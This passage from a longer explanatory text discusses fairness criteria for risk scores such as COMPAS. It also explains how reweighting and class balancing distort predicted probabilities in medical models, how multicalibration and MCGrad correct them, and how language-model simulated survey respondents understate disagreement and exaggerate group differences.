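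A simple version of this works on the Broward table. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Weighting the white defendants so that 59% of them are flagged raises their false positive rate from 23.5% to 45.1%, almost exactly the Black rate of 44.9%. Their false negative rate falls from 47.7% to 25.4%, compared with 28.0% for Black defendants. The gaps in error rates therefore come almost entirely from how often each group is flagged, and hardly at all from differences in how often Black and white defendants with the same flag status reoffend.

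The calculation can't show that COMPAS flagged the right number of people in each group. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass a test that controls for the model's own scores. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate as a score would also pass.

They also tried the method on US census survey data. Adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of income. The distribution of the other inputs explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance.

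### Which criterion should count

The mathematics makes a choice necessary but does not settle it. The case for calibration and a single threshold rests on how people use the score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 6 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge would have a reason to consider race when reading it. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, add that someone who has only a calibrated forecast can use it just as they would use the true probability. If wrongly releasing a defendant is $k$ times as harmful as wrongly detaining one, the least harmful rule is to detain everybody whose risk is above $1/(1+k)$, whatever their group. Equalising error rates means departing from this rule and treating people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race.

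This is a strong argument if the scores are informative and people agree on the costs. Chouldechova cites estimates of $k$ from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the threshold from 28% down to about 6%. As the base-rate example shows, calibration gives little protection against a crude score that ignores differences between members of a group.

People who prioritise equal error rates reason from the position of the person being scored. If a flag added twelve months of detention, then at the Broward error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in detention than white defendants who would not, despite having done nothing to warrant the difference. Chouldechova found similar gaps among defendants with few earlier offences, so long records alone do not explain the difference. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of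 the charge, the odds of a flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white ones.

The strength of this argument depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and a false positive may then benefit the person flagged. When a flag means detention, a large gap in false positive rates seems a serious harm even if the score is calibrated. But equalising the rates by making the scores worse for white defendants would not help the Black defendants harmed by the gap.

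A third objection is that both sides' figures count arrests rather than crimes. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people recorded as non-reoffenders may therefore have reoffended without being caught. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%, and a score calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

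In that example the true base rates are equal, so the theorem would not rule out a score that meets all three conditions for actual crime. Weights could correct the base rates only if someone knew what share of each group's reoffenders the police had caught, and arrest records don't show this. Pfohl and colleagues find a similar limit. When the chance that a case enters the data depends on both the outcome and the group, even the best predictor for those data can be miscalibrated in the population, by different amounts in different groups.

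## Disease-risk models: what reweighting does to predicted probabilities

Arrest records distort predicted risks because the chance of being recorded depends on both the outcome and the group. One popular fairness method deliberately creates the same dependence by assigning weights based on both. The harm is easiest to see in medicine, where predicted probabilities have to be accurate because a doctor may offer a treatment at a risk of 30% but not at 25%.

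### Weights by group and outcome

The subgroup weights that corrected the invented forum multiply every record in a group by the same number. In 2012 the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed weights that also depend on the outcome. A record in group $g$ with outcome $c$ gets the weight

$$w(g,c) = \frac{P(g)\,P(c)}{P(g,c)}.$$

A record's weight is the share of records that would combine its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Five of the seven white candidates and one of the three Hispanic candidates were promoted. White candidates get a weight of $0.7 \times 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.84$ if they were promoted and 1.4 if they weren't. Hispanic candidates get 1.8 if they were promoted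 and 0.6 if they weren't. In the weighted data, the promotion rate is 60% in both groups.

Suppose that, of 10,000 patients, 2,000 belong to a minority with a base rate of 13.5% for some disease, and the other 8,000 have a base rate of 10%. The overall rate is then 10.7%. Sick members of the minority get a weight of 0.79 and healthy ones 1.03, while sick members of the majority get 1.07 and healthy ones 0.99. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 10.7%.

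A model that sees each patient's group will learn the wrong risks from these data. Among patients in group $g$ with the same inputs, let $p$ be the share who have the disease. After weighting, the odds of disease among them (the ratio of sick to healthy) are

$$\frac{p\;w(g,1)}{(1-p)\;w(g,0)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{overall base-rate odds}}{\text{base-rate odds in group } g}.$$

The Kamiran-Calders weights multiply the minority's odds by $0.120/0.156 = 0.77$ and the majority's by 1.08. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, the model predicts 24.8% if the patient is in the minority and 31.6% if the patient is in the majority. Weights that depended on the group alone would leave the odds unchanged, because $w(g,1)$ and $w(g,0)$ would be equal.

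The smaller group's predictions shift more because the overall base rate is closer to the larger group's. If the group with the 13.5% base rate made up 80% of the patients instead, the model would predict 28.7% for its members whose true risk is 30%.

### Missed cases in simulated patients

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues measured how reweighting affects diagnosis, using simulated patients whose recorded outcomes were all correct. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the patients and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's base rate was always about 10%. For each of the six conditions, the researchers generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 patients. In each dataset, they trained models with and without the weights on 7,000 patients and tested them on the other 3,000. A case counted as detected if the model gave the patient a risk above 50%.

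The table shows the results for logistic regression when group A was the minority. The miss rate is the share of sick patients the model failed to detect.

| Base rate in group A | Change in A's miss rate | Change in B's miss rate | Gap between groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | +6.1 points | −2.1 points | 10.3 and 2.1 points |
| 7% | −11.2 points | +2.0 points | 15.8 and 2.6 points |

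The gap shrank in both rows, but for different reasons. When group A had the higher base rate, its miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. These additional misses accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain in parity. When group A had the lower base rate, 85% of the gain came from finding more of group A's cases.

Reweighting mostly shifted missed cases from one group to the other. Per 10,000 patients in the first row, the reweighted model missed about 16 more cases in group A and 17 fewer in group B. In the second row, it missed about 16 fewer in group A and 16 more in group B.

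The other five types of model, which included a random forest and a neural network, showed a similar pattern. When the minority had the higher base rate, its miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. The decision tree had almost no gap between the groups in this condition until the weights created one of 4.3 points.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the distortion. By the formula, with a cut-off of 50%, multiplying the minority's odds by 0.77 raises its effective cut-off to a true risk of 57%, while the majority's falls to 48%. The minority patients who lose their diagnosis have true risks between 50% and 57%. Slightly more than half of them are sick, so the model makes nearly as many new correct decisions as new mistakes, and accuracy barely changes. Accuracy also counts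 a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, although few doctors would.

The number of missed cases depends on the simulation's settings. Its predictors were unusually strong, so the models gave a random sick patient a higher risk than a random healthy one about 96% of the time. Ionescu and colleagues also tried only one cut-off. With weaker predictors, few patients would reach a predicted risk of 50%, and a clinic would need a lower cut-off. The shift in the odds doesn't depend on these settings, but it is exact only for a model that uses group membership as a predictor and can fit the weighted data.

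An analyst can also search for weights instead of calculating them with a formula. Saini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best weights found so far. On eleven datasets, it often gave a better compromise between fairness and predictive performance than the formula did, especially when the fairness goal was an equal rate of positive predictions in every group. But they measured performance by accuracy and by how well the model ranked people, so they could not have detected whether the predicted probabilities had become wrong.

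### When the records miss some of the disease

The weights can help if the recorded base rates are wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression in the United States. Women from ethnic and racial minorities are less likely to receive screening or treatment, so medical records probably miss more of their cases.

Suppose the true base rate is 10% in both groups, but doctors record only 70% of the minority's cases, at random, so the minority's recorded base rate is 7%. An unweighted model then predicts a 21% risk for a minority patient whose true risk is 30%. If the minority is a fifth of the patients, the weights raise this prediction to 26.8%. They also introduce a smaller error by lowering the prediction for a majority patient with the same true risk from 30% to 28.6%.

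The correction works here because the weights impose equal base rates and the true base rates are equal. If the minority really had a base rate of 7% and doctors had recorded every case, the records would look the same, but the weights would do harm. Choosing between these explanations takes outside evidence, such as a study that screens everyone. Researchers still debate whether the true rates of postpartum depression differ.

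### Correcting for rare outcomes

Many medical researchers make a similar change to their data when a disease is rare, because a model that calls everyone healthy would nearly always be right. They balance the training data until half of the records are cases. To do this, they delete healthy patients' records at random (undersampling), duplicate those of sick patients (oversampling), or create artificial sick patients by blending the measurements of real ones (SMOTE).

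If the true base rate is $\pi$, balancing the classes multiplies everyone's predicted odds by $(1-\pi)/\pi$. For a disease with a base rate of 1%, the factor is 99. A patient with a true risk of 1% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 5% gets 84%.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested all three methods with logistic regression on simulated data. They measured the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high.

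| Base rate | Intercept implied by the formula | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03.

They also used real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour on or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of them. Balancing did not help the models rank the women by risk, but it greatly inflated the predictions. By the formula, a woman with a true risk of 9% would get a prediction of about 30%. If doctors referred every woman with a predicted risk above 30% for specialist surgery, which might be reasonable if the predictions were accurate, they would refer many who didn't need it. With cut-offs of 30% or more, using the balanced models was worse than referring nobody, once the harm of unnecessary referrals was counted.

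The balanced model found more of the cancers than the unbalanced one at a cut-off of 50%, which is why people use balancing. But the researchers got similar results from the unbalanced model by lowering its cut-off to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data. Under the formula, a 50% cut-off with balancing is identical to a 19% cut-off without it, because balancing turns a risk equal to the base rate into 50%. Lowering the cut-off also leaves the predicted risks unchanged.

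### Recalibration

If a model's odds are all too high by the same factor, one number can repair them. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues took the balanced models' predictions $\hat p$ for the original, unbalanced training data and fitted

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where the constant $a$ is the only thing to estimate. This brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The one exception was a model with 24 predictors and, after undersampling, only about 50 patients. Researchers who know how they balanced the data can also calculate the correction directly, and *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a plug-in formula for this.

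*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compared six algorithms, including random forests and boosted trees, in 18 simulated situations. In every situation, models trained on unbalanced data were calibrated as well as or better than models trained on balanced data. Recalibrating the balanced models by adjusting the constant did not always fix them. One likely reason is that some balancing methods, SMOTE in particular, also make predictions too extreme, and adding a constant to everyone's log-odds can't correct that.

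*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing did not generally improve ranking, and it raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, one type of model ranked people equally well with and without over- or undersampling. Its Brier score was 0.027 on the original data, 0.162 after oversampling and 0.184 after undersampling. Predicting the 4% base rate for everyone would score 0.038, far better than either balanced model.

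A few of Andersen and colleagues' results favor balancing. Undersampling improved the ranking in the largest dataset, though it raised the Brier score there from 0.016 to 0.118. For cardiovascular deaths, SMOTE gave the best Brier score, 0.176 against 0.201 for the original data. But only about 3% of those patients died, and predicting 3% for everyone would score about 0.03, so something other than balancing must have gone wrong with all the models for that outcome. Andersen and colleagues balanced every dataset to equal numbers and did not test recalibration. They recommend training on the original data and moving the cut-off.

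A model trained with Kamiran-Calders weights needs a separate correction constant for each group, because the weights lower the predictions for one group and raise them for the other. In the example with 10,000 patients, these constants would restore the 30% predictions in both groups, but they would also undo the gain in parity.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Recalibrating each group separately works only if the groups don't overlap. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for every patient, and the patients are equal numbers of older women, older men, younger women and younger men, with true risks of 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Recalibrating for women raises their predicted risk to 25%, and recalibrating for older people does the same for them. An older woman belongs to both groups, but either correction gives her 25% when her true risk is 30%.

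Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration for this situation. The analyst chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in the collection and every prediction $v$,

$$\bigl|\,P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{member of } S,\ \text{prediction } v) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

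The formal definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group, where too few members share a prediction. The collection of groups can be very large, such as every group defined by some combination of four attributes. If the collection also includes the subgroups whose risks differ, a model can't satisfy the definition by giving everyone in a group that group's base rate.

Their method starts from any existing model and corrects it in a loop:

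1. Round the predictions to a limited number of values, such as whole percentages.
2. For every group and every value, compare the prediction with the actual rate of the outcome.
3. If a gap is larger than $\alpha$, move those members' predictions to the actual rate.
4. Check all the groups again, and stop when no large gap remains.

With women, men, older people and younger people as the groups, the loop could go as follows.

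| Members corrected | Actual rate | Fall in average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a prediction of 20% | 25% | 0.00125 |
| Older people with a prediction of 25% | 30% | 0.000625 |
| Younger people with a prediction of 25% | 20% | 0.000625 |
| Men with a prediction of 20% | 15% | 0.00125 |
| Older people with a prediction of 15% | 20% | 0.000625 |
| Younger people with a prediction of 15% | 10% | 0.000625 |

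The final predicted risk is correct for all four types of patient, even though the collection doesn't include "older women" as a group. The loop corrects the predictions for older women because it uses groups and current predictions together. A correction can make predictions worse for some members of a group. For example, the first correction moves the prediction for younger women from their true risk of 20% to 25%, and the third moves it back.

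The loop can't return to an earlier set of predictions, because every correction lowers the mean squared error, or Brier score. If a share $s$ of the population has prediction $v$ and actual rate $q$, those members contribute $s\left[(v-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right]$ to the score, as in the decomposition for reoffending scores. Moving the prediction to $q$ removes the first term, so the score falls by $s(v-q)^2$. In the example it falls from 0.160 to 0.155. If the loop corrects only gaps above 5 points that affect at least 1% of the population, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.000025. Starting from 0.160, the loop must stop within 6,400 corrections.

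The corrected model is more complicated than the original because it includes all the corrections. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the program saves the corrections as a list and applies them in the same order to each new case.

Kamiran-Calders weights and other parity constraints can move a prediction away from the true risk, which raises the expected squared error. Multicalibration moves predictions towards actual rates, so it doesn't require this loss of accuracy. It doesn't equalise error rates, which the impossibility theorems rule out when base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare a city that has an 80% chance of rain each day with one that has a 20% chance. Accurate forecasts will give a much higher chance of rain on the first city's sunny days than on the second's, because nobody can know in advance which days will be sunny.

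Someone who still wants equal error rates can impose them afterwards. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for several fairness constraints, the best way to do this is to adjust the cut-off using one number per group, even if the groups overlap. The weights in the simulated diagnosis also amounted to separate cut-offs, of 57% and 48%, but this was hard to see because they changed the reported risks.

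### How much data the groups need

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection and assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. If doctors record only 70% of a minority group's cases, the loop will calibrate the model to that 70%.

The correction loop also needs enough records to measure the actual rates. Among 10,000 patients, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about 100 members. If the model's predictions take ten values, that leaves an average of about ten members per value. If the true rate is 10%, the rate measured among ten people has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. A loop that corrected gaps of 5 points would mostly be adjusting for random variation, which could make predictions for new patients worse.

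*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes that, for a target error of $\varepsilon$, ordinary calibration needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records and multicalibration about $1/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many records for ordinary calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. The $1/\varepsilon^3$ figure is a worst case that applies when the number of groups can grow as the target gets stricter. With a small, fixed list of groups, multicalibration needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, because the analyst can measure the rate for every combination of memberships. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and can reach 1,024 with ten groups and over a million with twenty.

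These figures are optimistic for small groups, because the error measure multiplies each group's gaps by its share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population can't add more than 0.01 to the total error, however wrong its predictions are, so a target of 0.01 doesn't limit the group's errors. Limiting its average gap to 5 percentage points requires a target of 0.0005, which in the worst case takes about 8,000 times as many records.

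When a collection of groups is too large to list, such as every group that a small decision tree can define, a program has to search it for badly calibrated groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an efficient method that needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ records, where $d$ measures how rich the collection is. For some collections, measuring the multicalibration error of someone else's model is computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to check a hospital's risk score.

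### MCGrad and the size of the gains

A well-trained model may leave little for the loop to correct, because a flexible enough model should already have learned any simple adjustment for a group that would lower the error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) makes this argument for large networks. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), standard calibration methods also gave better multicalibration on some benchmarks than setting aside part of the data for a separate correction step. One such method is isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed rate while keeping the scores in order.

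Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *MCGRAD*, based on their experience at Meta. They found that engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so their program, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It fits a series of small decision trees that predict the outcome from these features and the model's current prediction. The trees find regions where the predictions are off and adjust those predictions. The program repeats this with the new predictions until the error on held-out data stops falling.

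On eleven public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original loop. These figures cover a very large set of groups that nobody had specified in advance. For a short list of specified groups, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original loop, which did much better when it was given the groups in advance.

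Meta then ran live tests of MCGrad on 27 models in everyday use. It significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard recalibration that fits a slope as well as a constant, on 24 of them. On another platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods.

| Change with MCGrad | Log loss | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 models, median | −1.4% | −54% |
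| 120 models, worst tenth begins at | 0.0% | +8% |
| 65 models, median | −0.9% | −58% |
| 65 models, worst tenth begins at | +1.8% | +26% |

The typical model became much better calibrated and very slightly more accurate. However, these figures measure calibration over all cases together, so they don't show how much any subgroup gained. The models on this platform also had not been calibrated before, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved part of the improvement. The live tests are stronger evidence of a practical benefit because the models there already used Platt scaling.

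Some models got worse despite the check on held-out data. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. In some cases the training and test records clearly came from different populations, and in others the engineers had weighted the training records but not the test records.

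## Language models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Large language models learn from text by mostly anonymous writers, so nobody can work out how much of it each group wrote, whereas hospital records usually include each patient's age and sex. Pollsters, marketing firms and social scientists still use these models to estimate what whole populations think, because a simulated survey takes minutes and costs very little.

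### How a simulated survey works

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes the usual method, called silicon sampling. A researcher writes a short description of a person, or persona, such as a woman in her thirties with a college degree. The researcher then gives the model the persona and a survey question, and instructs it to answer as that person would. Repeating this with many personas produces a simulated population, whose answers the researcher counts like those of real respondents.

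In the mixture formula from the forum example, the persona is part of the input $x$. It should move the prediction away from the average of everyone who wrote the training text and towards people who fit the description. The method depends on whether the model has learned the right distribution of answers for each persona. If it had, a researcher could use personas in the right proportions, draw one answer from each, and recover the population's distribution of answers without correcting the training text. The forum model with a flag for heavy posters needed no weights during fitting for the same reason.

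Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023) and used it to reproduce broad patterns in American political attitudes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out that they compared patterns across groups and did not check individual answers. Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with those of human respondents. According to Ziaei's summary in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), models tuned on human feedback leaned to the left of American demographic groups and reflected some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over.

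### Half the spread of opinion

Ziaei's own study measures how much disagreement remains in a simulated population. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about family, religion, politics and morals. Ziaei turned its respondents in 12 countries into personas of about 60 words, which gave their age, sex, country and religion and summarised their values and trust in others. Sixteen models predicted 10,000 answers to six questions. Accuracy was the share of predictions that matched the real person's answer. Spread was the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the human answers, calculated for each question in each country and then averaged. A spread of 1 means that the predicted answers vary as much as the human ones, and 0 means that all personas in a country give the same answer to a question.

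The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the further training that turned it into the chat model Tulu 3. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good replies. Preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two replies.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before tuning | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 |
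| After preference tuning on survey answers as well | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Each question's commonest answer | 52.6% | 0 |
| Each question's commonest answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 |

The model in the fourth row was the most accurate of the sixteen, but its answers had only half the spread of the human answers. The rule in the last row was even more accurate, although it represented no disagreement. It had an advantage, because Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the same data.

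This kind of flattening raises accuracy, just as always choosing the most likely move raised chess programs' move-matching accuracy. A researcher who picks the most accurate simulator will therefore tend to pick one that understates disagreement.

One of Ziaei's experiments shows how easily a training target can go wrong in this way. Ziaei rewarded a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for each answer in proportion to how common that answer was among people in the same country. If people give answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the model gives it with probability $q(a)$, the expected reward is proportional to $\sum_a q(a)\,p(a)$, which is largest when the model always gives the most common answer. Training raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but reduced spread from 0.73 to 0.21.

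The loss also varied widely between countries. The most accurate model had a spread of 0.87 for the United Kingdom and 0.73 for the United States, but only 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. For the question of whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, the model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents. This was correct for 79% of them, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44.

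### Best guesses and random draws

A spread below 1 isn't always a fault. A persona of 60 words doesn't determine a person's answers, so a program that makes a single best guess for each persona should vary less than real people do. For a persona $X$ and an answer $Y$, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

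Answers vary because personas differ and because people who share a persona disagree. Guessing the average answer for each persona can capture only the first kind of variation. Ziaei estimates from the human answers that ideal guesses of this kind would have a spread of about 0.31. A spread of 0.5 is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since the main test also used a single guess, each model's likeliest answer. But for Nigeria, where ideal guesses would also have a spread of 0.31, the model's guesses had a spread of only 0.11, so they missed differences that were present in the persona descriptions.

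Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities should restore the second part, as it does for a chess program that has learned the right distribution of moves. It did not do so here. At temperature 1, the most accurate model's spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and only 3.7% of its answers changed. The model must therefore have given its likeliest answer a probability of about 96% on average, although that answer was right only 58% of the time. The model's probabilities were badly overconfident, so sampling from them could not bring the disagreement back. (Ziaei did not try temperatures above 1.)

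Asking for the probabilities directly works better in some respects. When GPT-4o stated a percentage for each option and a program drew answers from those percentages, the spread rose from 0.61 to 1.34. That was too high, but the overall distribution moved somewhat closer to the human one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a clearer gain with four other models. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to American survey questions were 0.082 from the human distribution when it gave single answers and 0.017 when it gave probabilities.

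Those better totals did not come with more accurate predictions of individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a table of the most common answer in each demographic group. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On questions from the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8% and the best model 27.7%.

### Exaggerated party differences

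Simulated people disagree too little within a group, and models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared the answers of three models with those of respondents to three American surveys. The models were given personas that listed age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and the spread within each party was 41% to 91% of the human level. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in real people. GPT-6.1-Sol had the largest errors, but this may be partly because it answered all of a persona's questions at once.

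Chen and colleagues measured the same distortion as the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. This share can rise even if the gap between groups is accurate. If groups account for 10 units of variance and differences within them for 90, halving the standard deviation within groups cuts the 90 to 22.5 and raises the share from 10% to 31%. Bang and colleagues' separate figures show that models both exaggerate the gap between groups and understate the variation within them.

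These errors could easily mislead someone who uses a simulation to decide which group to address. Chen and colleagues estimate that the simulation would exaggerate the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and misidentify the most extreme group in half of the American cases.

Making the answers more random weakens the false correlations, but it also makes each simulated person inconsistent. In one of the surveys, people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. Qwen personas set up according to the usual advice (a higher temperature, life stories or an instruction to be diverse) switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases. A simulated panel would therefore show changes of opinion that never happened.

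Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and issues on which it disagrees with its party. They drew these traits at random from assumed distributions and adjusted the answers to match published results for each party. With Qwen, unrelated opinions were only 1.1 times as correlated as in real people, and 7.4% of answers changed sides. The results for GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed. The adjustment also requires existing results from a real survey that included the same questions.

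Simulated respondents can be unrealistic even when their totals for every question are correct. For each human respondent, Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance to the most similar simulated respondent over 100 questions. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each human to the most similar other human. A second sample of real people would score about 1. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew every answer independently from the true frequencies, ignoring which answers go together, scored 1.16. When the researchers corrected the models' totals for each question, their scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. Both comparison programs had an advantage because they were fitted to the respondents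 in the test.

### Weighting a million personas

Weights can correct the mix of personas. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the population and $q_g$ its share among the personas. If a share $m_g$ of the real group would say "yes" and a share $\hat m_g$ of the simulated group does, the error in the simulated total is

$$\sum_g q_g \hat m_g - \sum_g p_g m_g = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,\hat m_g + \sum_g p_g\,(\hat m_g - m_g).$$

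The first sum comes from having the wrong mix of groups, and weights of $p_g/q_g$ remove it. The second sum comes from wrong answers within groups. Weights don't remove it because they multiply every answer in a group by the same number, which is also why they failed in the vaccine surveys.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measured the demographic mix of NVIDIA's public set of a million Korean personas. They divided the personas into 204 groups by sex, age and province, and added up the absolute differences between each group's share of the personas and its share of the population. Half of that total is the total variation distance, which limits how large the first sum can be. The distance was 1.81 percentage points when they compared the personas with the April 2026 population register. Weighting the 204 groups reduced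 it to zero with almost no loss of precision, since the weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24.

The distance depended heavily on the choice of official statistics. Against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, it was 0.56 points, about what a million random draws from that census would produce. Including foreign residents raised it to 1.42 points. Part of the difference from the 2026 register arose because the population had aged. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register moved by 1.60 points, and the share of adults aged 70 or over rose from 15.2% to 16.3%. An analyst who weights to old figures, or to citizens when the question concerns residents, could therefore introduce an error about as large as the one the weights were meant to remove.

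Wrong answers within groups are a much larger problem. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared answers that two language models, Gemini and EXAONE, had generated for personas from the same set with a survey of about 8,700 Koreans. The survey covered habits such as using YouTube or paying for online content. Within 14 groups defined by sex and age, the simulated rates differed from the survey rates by an average of about 14 percentage points. Weights for sex and age cannot change any of those rates. Errors in opposite directions might partly cancel in a national total, but the figures for individual groups would still be wrong.

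The persona set also contains nobody under 19, while the survey's youngest group runs from 10 to 19. The simulated figures for that group came entirely from 19-year-old personas, and they matched real 19-year-olds better than they matched the group as a whole. Weighting could not correct this because, as with the forum's silent readers, there was no data from the missing people to weight.

Two other studies tried weights directly. Chen and colleagues weighted their simulated groups to match population shares, which left the distance between Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and the human answers to the World Values Survey at 0.037. Bang and colleagues weighted personas so that their answers matched published totals, but the error in the correlations between issues barely changed.

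Weights can correct more if the simulated questionnaires already contain realistic combinations of answers. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained one model to predict how common each answer is and another on complete questionnaires from real people. The second model generated 16 candidate questionnaires per person, and they weighted whole questionnaires so that the totals matched the first model's predictions. For a European survey in countries outside the training data, this reduced the average error in Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well related answers agree, from 0.49 to 0.03. The totals for single questions were as accurate as before. The models learned from 28,268 real questionnaires, but in a separate test on new questions, 1,000 were enough to reduce the error from 0.41 to 0.07.

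### Correcting with a small human sample

Simulating more people doesn't reduce the bias. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, a 2026 paper on correcting simulated data, simulated ratings for an American election survey varied so little that ordinary margins of error almost never contained the real averages. The vaccine surveys also had narrow margins of error around a wrong answer.

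A small random sample of real people can measure the bias and remove it. Suppose a model produces simulated answers $\hat y_i$ for $N$ people, and $n$ other people from the same population also give real answers $y_j$. The corrected estimate in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda \hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(y_j - \lambda \hat y_j\right),$$

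where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the simulation counts. For example, the model might predict "yes" for 70% of a large population and for 68% of a hundred real respondents, only 50% of whom actually say "yes". With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $70 + 50 - 68 = 52\%$. With $\lambda = 0$, it is the human average of 50%. The model's bias appears in both sums with opposite signs, so it cancels on average for any $\lambda$.

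Krsteski and colleagues tested this with 100 human answers on one question about diet and two about economics and politics. The four ways of simulating answers had average errors of 35% to 86% before correction and 3% to 5% afterwards.

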